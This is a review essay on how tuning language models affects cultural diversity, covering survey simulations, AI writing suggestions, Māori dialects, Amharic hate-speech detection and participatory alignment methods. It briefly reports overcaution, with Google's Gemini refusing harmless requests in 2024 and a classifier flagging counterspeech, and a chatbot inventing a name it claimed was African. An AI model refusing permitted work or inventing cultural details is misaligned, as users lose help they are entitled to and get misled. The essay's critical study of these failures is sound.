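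Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned cultural patterns that carried over to religion. A general shift towards higher numbers would explain the results just as well, and would better explain the harm to the Chinese groups. The same method failed on a small Qwen model, which moved further from four of the five Chinese groups they had trained it to match. One question and three countries are too few to establish how often such side effects occur, but the results show why a developer should check countries outside the training set. The average change across all the untrained groups was not statistically significant for either model.

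Tuning can also make models match small groups within a country less well, though less consistently than *Aligned but Flattened* suggests. For the Nigerian group that models matched worst, Qwen 2.5's score fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training on all 14 countries. Two other models' scores also fell, one of them barely, while three models' scores rose. All six models scored lower than their original versions only when the training data left out Americans and Australians.

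### How much of the lost variety is cultural

The diversity score doesn't separate disagreement between countries from disagreement within them. Suppose two countries both split 50/30/20 on an unordered question. A random person from one would disagree with a random person from the other 62 per cent of the time, so human diversity would be 62 even though the two countries had the same split. The human figure of 37.9 is therefore a poor target for cultural difference. A model could represent every difference between countries correctly and still score lower because it didn't represent differences between individuals.

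Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, avoid this problem by comparing models with each country's most common answers. (Three of the researchers also wrote *Aligned but Flattened*, so the two studies are not independent.) They used 19 cultures and 18 models in all. In the main test, one model played five agents, from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, which answered 223 survey questions. The distance between two agents was

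distance = √Σ(x − y)² / √Σ(largest possible difference)²

where x and y are their answers to a question and the sums run over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average distance between the countries' real majority answers was 44.1. The most varied model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36.1. GPT-5.4 reached only 25.1, less than the older and smaller GPT-5 mini at 31.4.

Individual disagreement can't explain this gap, because each country contributed a single set of answers. Random variation in the models' answers alone accounted for a score of 7 to 15, so the real gap may be wider. But majority answers can exaggerate national differences, since two countries that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 have opposite majorities and almost the same opinions. The gap is good evidence that models understate differences between national majorities, but its exact size means little.

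Across the 18 models, alignment and diversity had a correlation of −0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.37. That interval is too wide to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Xu and colleagues also found that using different models for different countries could improve both scores at once, so a closer match need not reduce diversity. One combination scored 3.2 points higher on diversity and 1.2 higher on alignment than a comparable system with a single model. However, letting the agents see one another's answers reduced diversity by 1.3 points on average.

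Preference tuning can also reduce variety unrelated to nationality. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared ten models with 7 billion parameters, in pairs that differed mainly in whether the model had been tuned on preferences, either human or AI. In one test, the models simulated different people and named the colour each person most associated with each of 199 words. Each simulated person answered twice, so the researchers could distinguish a person's own inconsistency from lasting differences between people.

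Real people scored 15.8 on this measure of difference, and every model scored lower. The preference-tuned models were usually no more varied than their counterparts without that tuning, and often less so. A second test, on which animals or politicians are most alike, also showed a small average loss of variety. The exceptions were mostly Gemma models at higher randomness settings. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question increased variety more than describing a person's race, job and home town did. The human participants were in the United States or took part in studies by American researchers, so these results show a loss of individual differences but not how much cultural difference is lost with it.

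### Wording, role-play and nationality

A survey score can also depend on how the researcher asks the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. In another test, models chose between job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons before choosing changed some preferences substantially.

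Other researchers had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They also doubt that prompts can make models represent a culture reliably. With a standard role-play prompt, models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt with real examples cut the ratio to 1.9. The comparison is probably somewhat harsh, since a country's average lies closer to another average than a model's single choice does. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate cultural evaluation in general.

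This criticism makes small differences between models or countries unreliable. Gemma 2's gain of 1.7 points in alignment, for instance, could depend on the format. The fall in diversity after fine-tuning is still credible because it was large, appeared in all six models with two training sets, and was measured with the same questions in the same format before and after. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten descriptions of the respondent for all but the oldest model, so the overall gain from cultural prompting is also fairly reliable, though it may not hold for a given country.

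*Aligned but Flattened* used English role-play throughout, which probably makes models look less varied than they could be. In the study of everyday norms described earlier, models understated variation less when prompted in local languages, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that prediction worked better than role-play for three of the four models they tested. The gap between the models and the human figure is therefore uncertain. However, the original models were given the same roles in the same language, so the fall in variation after tuning is not in doubt, at least in English.

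The hardest objection to answer from these studies is that nationality is a poor proxy for culture. "Nigerian" covers speakers of Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and hundreds of other languages. The diversity formula compares only people from different countries, so a model that gave one answer for all Nigerians and another for all Chinese people could score well. The results show that fine-tuned models distinguish poorly between national groups, but they provide much less evidence about communities within or across borders.

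### Restoring the range of opinion

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) replaced the country's name with descriptions of individual people's values. The researchers sampled respondents from ten countries and turned their answers on subjects such as religion and authority into short descriptions. A model then answered other survey questions once for each description, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4.

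Describing people's values in the prompt predicted countries' average answers better than naming the country in most cases, with the largest gains for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Adding a person's nationality to the description helped only modestly, which suggests that nationality is mostly a rough substitute for values that a prompt can state directly.

The simulated answers still varied less than real ones, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probabilities:

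new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

where p is the model's probability for an option and r is the option's position on the scale. Raising T spreads the answers out, which alone would usually pull their average towards the middle. The researchers choose β to put the average back where it was. They set T using other questions, and the adjusted answers came much closer to the human spread without losing accuracy on the average.

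Tuning a model to match a national culture requires survey data from the population, and Abels and colleagues warn that the method doesn't predict what any individual thinks. It suits a researcher who wants to simulate a thousand Ghanaians. But an assistant talking to a Ghanaian user usually doesn't know that person's values or how they compare with other Ghanaians' values, and giving the national majority's answer would be wrong for many users. The assistant could ask what the user thinks, or explain that people in Ghana disagree.

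## Flattened norms in writing, dialect and images

The survey studies tested models without human users. People can edit or ignore a model's suggestions, so a bias in its answers may never reach the text they send. Experiments with writers show how much of that bias ends up in their text.

### Writing with AI suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Twenty-four Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided. The other 65 saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key. GPT-4o had the topic but not the writer's location. Its first suggestion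 was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and always Christmas for a festival.

Agarwal and colleagues converted each piece into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Similarity also rose within each country, so part of the change came from everybody accepting the same phrases. To see which country's writing moved more, they compared assisted writers from one country with unaided writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Both shifts are small. The results also look more certain than they are, because the significance tests treated thousands of pairs of essays by the same few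 dozen writers as independent.

For leave-request emails, a simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country 82.9 per cent of the time when the writer worked unaided, but only 60 per cent when the writer had suggestions. Guessing "India" for every assisted email would have scored 55 per cent. Leave requests mention few foods or festivals, so the suggestions probably reduced differences in style. Grammar correction doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. The one specific change the study identified was in vocabulary. Indian writers repeated words more than Americans did when writing unaided, but not when they had suggestions.

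Descriptions also became more generic. One unaided writer described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps, while an assisted writer described family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". The choice of subject changed less. Three of the 36 assisted Indian writers mentioned sushi as a favourite and none of the unaided ones did, but three is too few to show that the suggestions changed anyone's preferences.

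Different people wrote with and without suggestions, so nobody knows what a given person would have written alone. Indian writers also took 53 per cent of their text from suggestions, compared with 42 per cent for Americans, so heavier use may explain some of the stronger shift among Indians.

The closest follow-up, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), analysed emails to a supervisor by 86 Japanese and 89 American workers, each writing in their own language. Each worker wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect AI draft with more apologies and softened requests. The researchers counted such markers of indirectness per 100 words and found more in unaided Japanese emails than in unaided American ones.

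| Writers | Change with direct draft | Change with indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing changed most when the draft clashed with their own customs, so the effect isn't limited to Western models and non-Western users. But this pattern follows almost automatically from how little people edited. On average, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. People who keep nearly all of a draft end up with its style, so the change is largest for those whose own style differed most from it.

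Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts to differ as much as possible. For the leave request, the direct draft came from an English prompt to Gemini, and Japanese participants received a translation. Drafts from Japanese prompts were generally more indirect, with 10.5 markers per 100 words compared with 7.8 for English prompts, so a Japanese worker who prompts in Japanese would usually see a smaller mismatch. The experiment shows how readily people adopt a draft's style, but it doesn't show how much today's tools change the style of Japanese email.

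Language models can also remove local style when asked to make English more professional. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five open models, including Apertus, rewrite Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. When asked to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed 71.5 per cent of politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", but only 37.1 per cent of local vocabulary. Asking them to preserve regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29 per cent.

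The size of the problem is uncertain. Navneet and colleagues report an overall loss of 10 per cent, but in their count by type, 53 per cent of all markers disappeared under the first prompt. The lower figure seems to include texts that had no markers to lose. No speakers of these varieties judged the results, and some speakers would welcome some of the changes counted as losses. For example, a user who asks for correct grammar probably wants "discuss about" changed to "discuss".

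### Te reo Māori without its regions

ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity write fluent te reo Māori, the Māori language, in the standardised form used in schools and on national television, according to a May 2026 IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University (2026) reposted. This form leaves out dialect variants. For "to listen", 1News' *What is real?* (2025) gives *whakarongo* as the general form, *hakarongo* for the Ngāpuhi iwi in the north, *whakarono* for Tūhoe and *whakaroko* for Ngāi Tahu.

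Listeners can tell from these differences where a speaker belongs. Peter Keegan, in *Māori Dialect Issues and Māori Language Ideologies in the Revitalisation Era*, explains that younger speakers often signal their iwi through pronunciation, idiom, vocabulary and spelling. If a Tūhoe student had a chatbot draft a speech in the general form, the Māori could be correct but give no sign that the speaker is Tūhoe. The loss would matter most on a marae, a community's meeting ground. Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024) describes the discomfort that people who want to sound authentic feel when speaking generic Māori there. Many young speakers want to sound like their grandfathers but grew up without hearing native speakers of their dialect, and a chatbot that uses only the general form can't help them learn it.

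The claim about chatbots is a journalist's observation rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show whether a model would use Tūhoe forms on request. Writers disagree about whether Māori has a single standard. Keegan writes that nobody had promoted a standard form of Māori, and that standardisation had mostly meant new vocabulary and consistent spelling. Taiuru, who writes about Māori and technology, argues that one dialect became standard mainly because early missionaries translated religious texts into it. Microsoft attributes the erosion of dialects to urbanisation, centralised language resources and the wish to fit in. All these causes predate chatbots, which probably write the general form because most available text uses it.

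Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, says in the university's *A voice for the future* (2025) that support in another dialect is better than none, but that young people connect more strongly with their own. He and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings. A chatbot that writes the dialect would need far more material.

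### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google had paused the image tool by 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

Google explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The company said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want variety. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the model itself or added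 instructions to users' requests.

Variety is a sensible default for the dog walker because the request doesn't specify the person's appearance, but a request for Vikings largely does. Gemini applied the same default to both, which made the people within a picture more varied but made different times and places look more alike. This flattening didn't favour a Western majority, unlike most of the cases researchers have studied.

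Google turned off all generation of images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring it. The feature used Imagen 2, an image model that is now long out of date, so the case is evidence about a design mistake rather than about current systems.

### Hate speech in Amharic and Afan Oromo

Moderation systems also have to recognise local norms, including local insults. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook by submitting advertisements containing hate speech in Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. Facebook had said it could detect such material automatically, but its systems approved the advertisements, which the group never published. According to PBS, Meta admitted that the advertisements should not have been approved. A week later the group submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too.

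The International Crisis Group links such failures to a lack of investment. Meta operated in more than 110 languages but moderated only 70, usually adding languages during a crisis. According to internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta's hate speech algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo.

Outsiders can't test Meta's classifiers directly, but *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested three publicly available ones on 838 Ethiopian posts that two people had labelled. Perspective, Google's general toxicity classifier, accepts neither Amharic nor Afan Oromo, so Chala also gave it human translations into English.

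| Classifier | Amharic hate speech detected (%) | Afan Oromo hate speech detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, with English translations | 11 | 9 |
| African-language model, tuned on Amharic examples | 64 | 17 |
| Amharic-only model | 56 | – |

The result for Perspective is consistent with the problem with *inyenzi*, the Rwandan insult that looks harmless in English. Hateful meaning in these languages often depends on proverbs, religious phrases or changing names for groups, so a translation can preserve the words but lose that meaning. The classifiers also flagged posts that weren't hateful. In 17 of 20 cases where the African-language model wrongly flagged an Amharic post, the post was counterspeech, meaning a reply that challenged hate speech. One of the 20 fact-checkers and counter-speakers Chala interviewed complained that moderation detects "the sensitive words but not the purpose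 of the post".

Chala attributes the African-language model's fall from 64 to 17 per cent to scarce data. The comparison shows how the model performs on a language without training examples. But Chala says in one place that the dataset covers Afan Oromo and in another that it has no Afan Oromo training data, so the examples may have existed but gone unused. More data would also not be enough on its own. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises a study from DAIR, a research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, which found that platforms neglected the knowledge of dialects, cultural practices and social context they needed during Ethiopia's Tigray war.

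### Alignment, scarce data or the user's choice

Google's admission makes Gemini the only one of these cases with direct evidence that alignment was the cause. Navneet and colleagues also blame alignment for the loss of politeness markers, but they tested only finished models. Without testing the same models before post-training, they can't tell whether "kindly" became less likely during preference tuning or was already unlikely after pretraining. Their prompt also asked for professional English, which caused some of the change.

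Before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted its suggestions once the text gave an Indian context. Scarce data is therefore a poor explanation for why it suggested pizza and Christmas. The model had information about Indian subjects but defaulted to Western ones. That default could come from the balance of its pretraining text or from later tuning, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

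For Māori dialects and Afan Oromo, a shortage of data is the more likely cause, though missionaries, broadcasters and company budgets contributed to that shortage. A model with little data may also invent details about a culture. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, said in an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026) that a chatbot offered her a name that "sounded" African but couldn't name a language it came from when she asked.

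Users' choices matter because suggestions affect a text only if someone accepts them. In Sakai and colleagues' study, 97 per cent of eligible Japanese participants opened both AI drafts, compared with 64 per cent of Americans, some of whom said their own words felt more genuine. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which examines traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts, reports that having a model rewrite whole abstracts weakened these traces more than the arrival of language models had in published work. It treats the rewriting result as an upper limit, since researchers who use such tools probably apply them selectively.

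People may accept a draft without preferring its style. A Japanese worker might keep a blunt email because it sounds modern, because editing takes effort, or because they don't notice the bluntness. Sakai and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these reasons. Offering workers a direct and an indirect draft side by side would show which style they choose when both take the same effort.

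## Bringing local experts and contributors into alignment

Developers collect data for preference tuning by showing people several answers and recording which one they choose. People with local knowledge can rank answers, but they can also write training examples, write the rules a model learns from, design tests and try to provoke failures. A written example can show a model an answer it would never have produced, whereas ranking only selects among existing answers, usually written by a model.

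### Writing examples

An expert can write both a request and the answer a knowledgeable local would give. The taarof experiment showed that a few hundred examples can be enough for one custom, but each custom needs its own set. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) calls large-scale human annotation across cultures "nearly impossible" and proposes putting cultural expertise into software agents instead.

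*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) built its dataset almost entirely with language models. A Mistral model sorted about 30,000 existing prompts about culture under a UNESCO classification. A Llama model wrote more prompts for categories that had few, GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and Llama filtered out any it rated unhelpful, harmful or untrue. Besides the researchers, the only people involved were three graduates who checked the sorting of 100 prompts. More than half of the resulting 1,500 English examples concern festivals, and one concerns opera.

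In the paper's own illustration, a good answer to "Should alcohol be served at all family gatherings?" is that practices vary and that a respectful host considers everyone's preferences. Nobody could object to that, but a host in Morocco or Georgia would learn nothing from it. The project's list of failures is more useful:

- stereotyping
- homogenisation, or flattening within a culture
- over-sanitisation, which refuses or hedges until nothing cultural is left
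- context collapse, which applies a norm in the wrong setting

Kashyap and colleagues report at least one of these in 36.4 per cent of answers from CulturePark, a model tuned on cultural data, and in 54.9 per cent of those from an ordinary Qwen model. They acknowledge that automated scoring may miss local nuance and contested norms.

Even a brief review by a native speaker can catch errors that a model or a foreign engineer would miss. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech-recognition project for three Kenyan languages in which a Kalenjin speaker pointed out that some bracketed codes in the transcripts, such as one for a pause, were annotators' marks, not spoken words.

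### Ranking answers

Ranking takes less skill than writing, so developers can recruit far more people for it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts, many on values or controversies. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, so wages came to roughly £16,000 for 8,011 conversations. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can see who preferred what. However, all the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

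PRISM's varied raters chose among answers that were much alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) established this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* before building a larger dataset, Community Alignment. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for them, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, in a local language, and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's default reply. The researchers had prepared the other three, one balanced and two leaning towards opposite values.

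Most of the requests tested the two scales of Tao and colleagues' value map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and a GPT-4o judge placed the answers on the scales. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and their answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

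The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more people's scores vary than models' scores. Each person's score is based on a third of the requests and each model's on all of them, so chance alone would spread people's scores more widely. But that would not explain why all 21 models fall on the same side of both scales.

This lean matters for preference tuning because developers usually produce the candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, independently. Suppose a model gives a traditional answer 4 per cent of the time. The chance that a rater finds at least one among four candidates is

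1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15

which is also the average that Zhang and colleagues measured. A religious rater would usually have to choose among four secular answers, so training on that choice would teach the model nothing about religion. At the same rate, a developer would need about 23 independent answers for a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help.

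The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four candidates together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

| | Four independent answers | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with a traditional answer (%) | 15 | 60 |
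| Sets with a survival-oriented answer (%) | 30 | 53 |
| How often the fine-tuned model beat the original (%) | Close to chance | About 70–90 |

For the last row, the team used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o judge answers as a rater who always preferred one value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on GPT-4o's choices by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and a form of reinforcement learning. The Llama models learned almost nothing about the chosen value from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, but learned it well from answers that a single model had written together.

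The same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results. The comparison between sampling methods is still fair, but it doesn't show whether people with traditional values would like the tuned model. It also tests the sampling method rather than the finished dataset. For that dataset, 3,603 annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same question, whereas PRISM had one rater per prompt.

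Community Alignment is a clear advance for values that models have learned but seldom express. It does much less for norms they haven't learned, because a model still writes the candidate replies. A model that hasn't learned taarof could write four quite different replies to the Iranian taxi driver and accept the free ride in all of them, so an expert would have to write one that declines it.

### Three ways to serve people who disagree

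Even when a developer knows that people want different answers, the model still has to give an answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims for a model that serves people with different values. The request "I'm struggling with a loss", which Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate a split between religious and secular users, shows how the aims differ.

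| Aim | Reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present several views ("Overton" pluralism) | Mentions the comfort many people find in faith, and the time and company that help others | Can give a weak view the same standing as a strong one |
| Be steerable to one view | Speaks of faith if the user has asked for a religious perspective | Broad labels such as "Hindu" invite stereotypes |
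| Match a population's spread ("distributional" pluralism) | Offers religious comfort 60 times in 100 if 60 per cent of the population would | Ignores who is asking |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues define a model's window as every answer with some supporting evidence, or with which a significant part of the population would agree. The distributional aim has a stricter definition:

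P(model gives answer y to question x) ≈ P(a member of group g gives answer y to question x)

This target suits survey simulation better than conversation, because a grieving person receives only one of the hundred replies. An assistant can present several views by default and steer once the user has said what they want. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a single small model to present several views.

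The aims also call for different contributors. To match a spread of views, a developer needs a representative sample. To check steering, it needs members of the group the model is being steered toward. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer when told the user's group without representing that group faithfully. To present several views, a developer needs someone to judge which views are reasonable, which can't be decided only by counting how many people hold each view.

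### Writing the rules

A short list of written principles, such as the Apertus charter, is easier to inspect than 233,000 rankings. Anthropic introduced this approach as constitutional AI, and in its version the model also revises its own answers to fit the principles.

Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, propose that native speakers and cultural experts write these principles. Both work in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. They also want the language specialists whom platforms employ mainly to label posts to become "semantic engineers", who would design the categories and links between concepts that a system uses to recognise harm. For example, a Kannada specialist might define which caste-coded terms are insults, and among whom, instead of labelling posts one at a time using categories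 written in California.

Mukherjee and Mathew argue that written principles make failures easier to diagnose. If a model overlooks a caste insult, a tester could find out whether it failed to recognise the word or recognised it but ignored the principle. This works only if models follow individual principles reliably, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that earlier research had not investigated whether they do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that training on principles can also make a model less helpful, and that the model-written training data can make small models collapse, as happened with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The risk of collapse matters for communities that can afford only small models.

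The proposal would also be expensive for platforms, which would need policy teams in each region and a permanent budget for language work, and it would slow their launches. It acknowledges that an authoritarian government could use the same method to enforce conformity. It responds that a Western monopoly creates resentment that strengthens authoritarianism. That may be true, but a government could still choose the "community" authors itself.

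The closest trial used American adults instead of a language community. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 people and asked them how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275, and ranked these by

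consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where A and B are two clusters of people who voted alike. A statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.81. One with 95 per cent support in one group and 70 in the other scores 0.67. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first would have become a principle.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's list of principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained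 the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

The trial shows that a developer can train a working model on principles from the public, but not that the model obeys them, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. They also decided for themselves which statements to delete or merge, how to reword them as instructions and where to set the cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's.

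*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula does give a smaller group some protection, because a statement fails if either group strongly opposes it. But it also excludes any norm that only one group holds. Participants could vote "Pass / Unsure", which does not count as agreement. If 40 per cent of one group had never heard of a custom and passed, the custom's score could not exceed 0.60, even if nobody objected to it. The method finds common ground, so it would have to be run within a community to find that community's norms.

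### Designing tests and provoking failures

A test determines what a developer notices, but the model changes only if the developer acts on the result. Local people can write test questions, as IndQA's experts did, and they can also judge what a model produces. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities judged AI-generated illustrated stories about their cultures. They made 18,805 marks on 199 stories, showing which passages and parts of images fitted or clashed with the culture. They also met to discuss their judgements, and the researchers drew the categories of error from those discussions instead of fixing them in advance.

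A less resource-intensive option is to have community members check whether marking criteria drafted by a model make sense. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests this as a first check and recommends fuller collaboration if the draft differs sharply from the community's understanding.

Outsiders can also get the purpose of a test wrong. Speech recognition developers would normally count every unrecognised word as an error. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a community may not want a system to recognise or record certain speech, because of cultural protocol, privacy or resistance to surveillance. A system that recognised more of that speech would score higher on the test but be worse for the community.

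Some testers write requests meant to make a model break its rules, and developers can turn the successful ones into tests or training examples. A Rwandan tester might put *inyenzi* into a joke to see whether the model repeats it. This testing has to continue after release because people invent new insults. It can also make a model too cautious, like the classifier that flagged counterspeech in Chala's study, so testers should also supply harmless uses of the same words, such as *inyenzi* in a question about getting rid of cockroaches.

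### Experts or ordinary users

*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that developers have sidelined human expertise. They collect facts and survey answers without saying what a culturally suitable reply would be, which leaves the model to define it. The paper calls for models to produce "thick" outputs, a term adapted from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Geertz noted that a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement, and that only someone who understands the setting can tell them apart. The paper proposes that social scientists define the cultural setting for each use of a model and study real conversations there.

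They present no experiment. They also assume that people know much of their culture by instinct and struggle to explain it, so an anthropologist or a native speaker may be unable to write it down as rules. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports a similar problem in matching models to individual experts' judgements, where the experts' stated criteria and reasoning often helped less than expected. Experts may therefore contribute more by correcting particular answers than by writing general principles.

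Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, argue for involving ordinary raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on different groups' ratings. Men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic on the study's scale than models trained on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that experts' technical knowledge should serve democratic inclusion, not replace it.

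Their results show that it matters which ordinary people do the rating, but the researchers trained no model on experts' ratings, so they can't say whether experts or ordinary people are the better source. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored the trained models, and the researchers checked that judge against human experts. Members of the same group disagreed a good deal with one another, so no single rater could have represented "women" or "conservatives".

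A division of labour may work better than a choice between the two. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, let the public decide what a model should achieve in conversations about mental health, and had seven mental health experts work out how. About 300 Americans discussed their aims, GPT-4 drafted objectives from the discussion, the experts refined them, and another 300 or so people voted. Support for the final sets was between 96 and 98 per cent. The experts then helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each type of conversation and judged how far each rule would advance the objectives. A model's answer receives

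score = Σ(how well it follows a rule × the rule's weight) / Σ(weights)

where following a rule fully counts as 1 and breaking it as −1. If an answer follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5. On 65 test answers, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' own assessments.

The same arrangement could work for local norms. Korean speakers could say that an assistant should never embarrass an older relative, and linguists could specify which verb endings that requires. But Konya and colleagues looked only for objectives that nearly everyone shared, and people agree more about what they want in a crisis than about gender roles.

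For many norms, anyone who grew up with them is a relevant expert. The native Persian speakers who did well on the taarof role-plays did not need training in linguistics. Specialists matter more for language that most speakers rarely encounter, such as new coded insults or ritual language. Either way, a developer first has to specify which population the model is for. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on alignment with social values and found that researchers often failed to define that population.

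### Consultation, pay and disagreement

A company can ask a community for advice and then ignore it. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) describe this using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation". On the lowest rungs, organisers stage participation to approve decisions they have already made. The middle rungs are tokenism, where organisers listen but have no duty to act, and at the top citizens share or hold power. The Danish team admits that open calls for citizens' suggestions are mostly tokenism. It therefore proposes giving a committee of citizens and developers real authority over the principles of a national model.

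The team tested the idea only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When developers held half the seats, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful principles until more than 55 per cent of citizens were malicious. When at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, the process failed if developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, but worked if they held three-quarters. The simulation assumes that developers are always honest and that every principle is either harmful or not. A community that distrusts the developer would reject the first assumption, and disputes about local norms often violate the second. Even with no malicious citizens, only 77 per cent of harmless proposals were accepted, because the committee could handle just 20 items a round.

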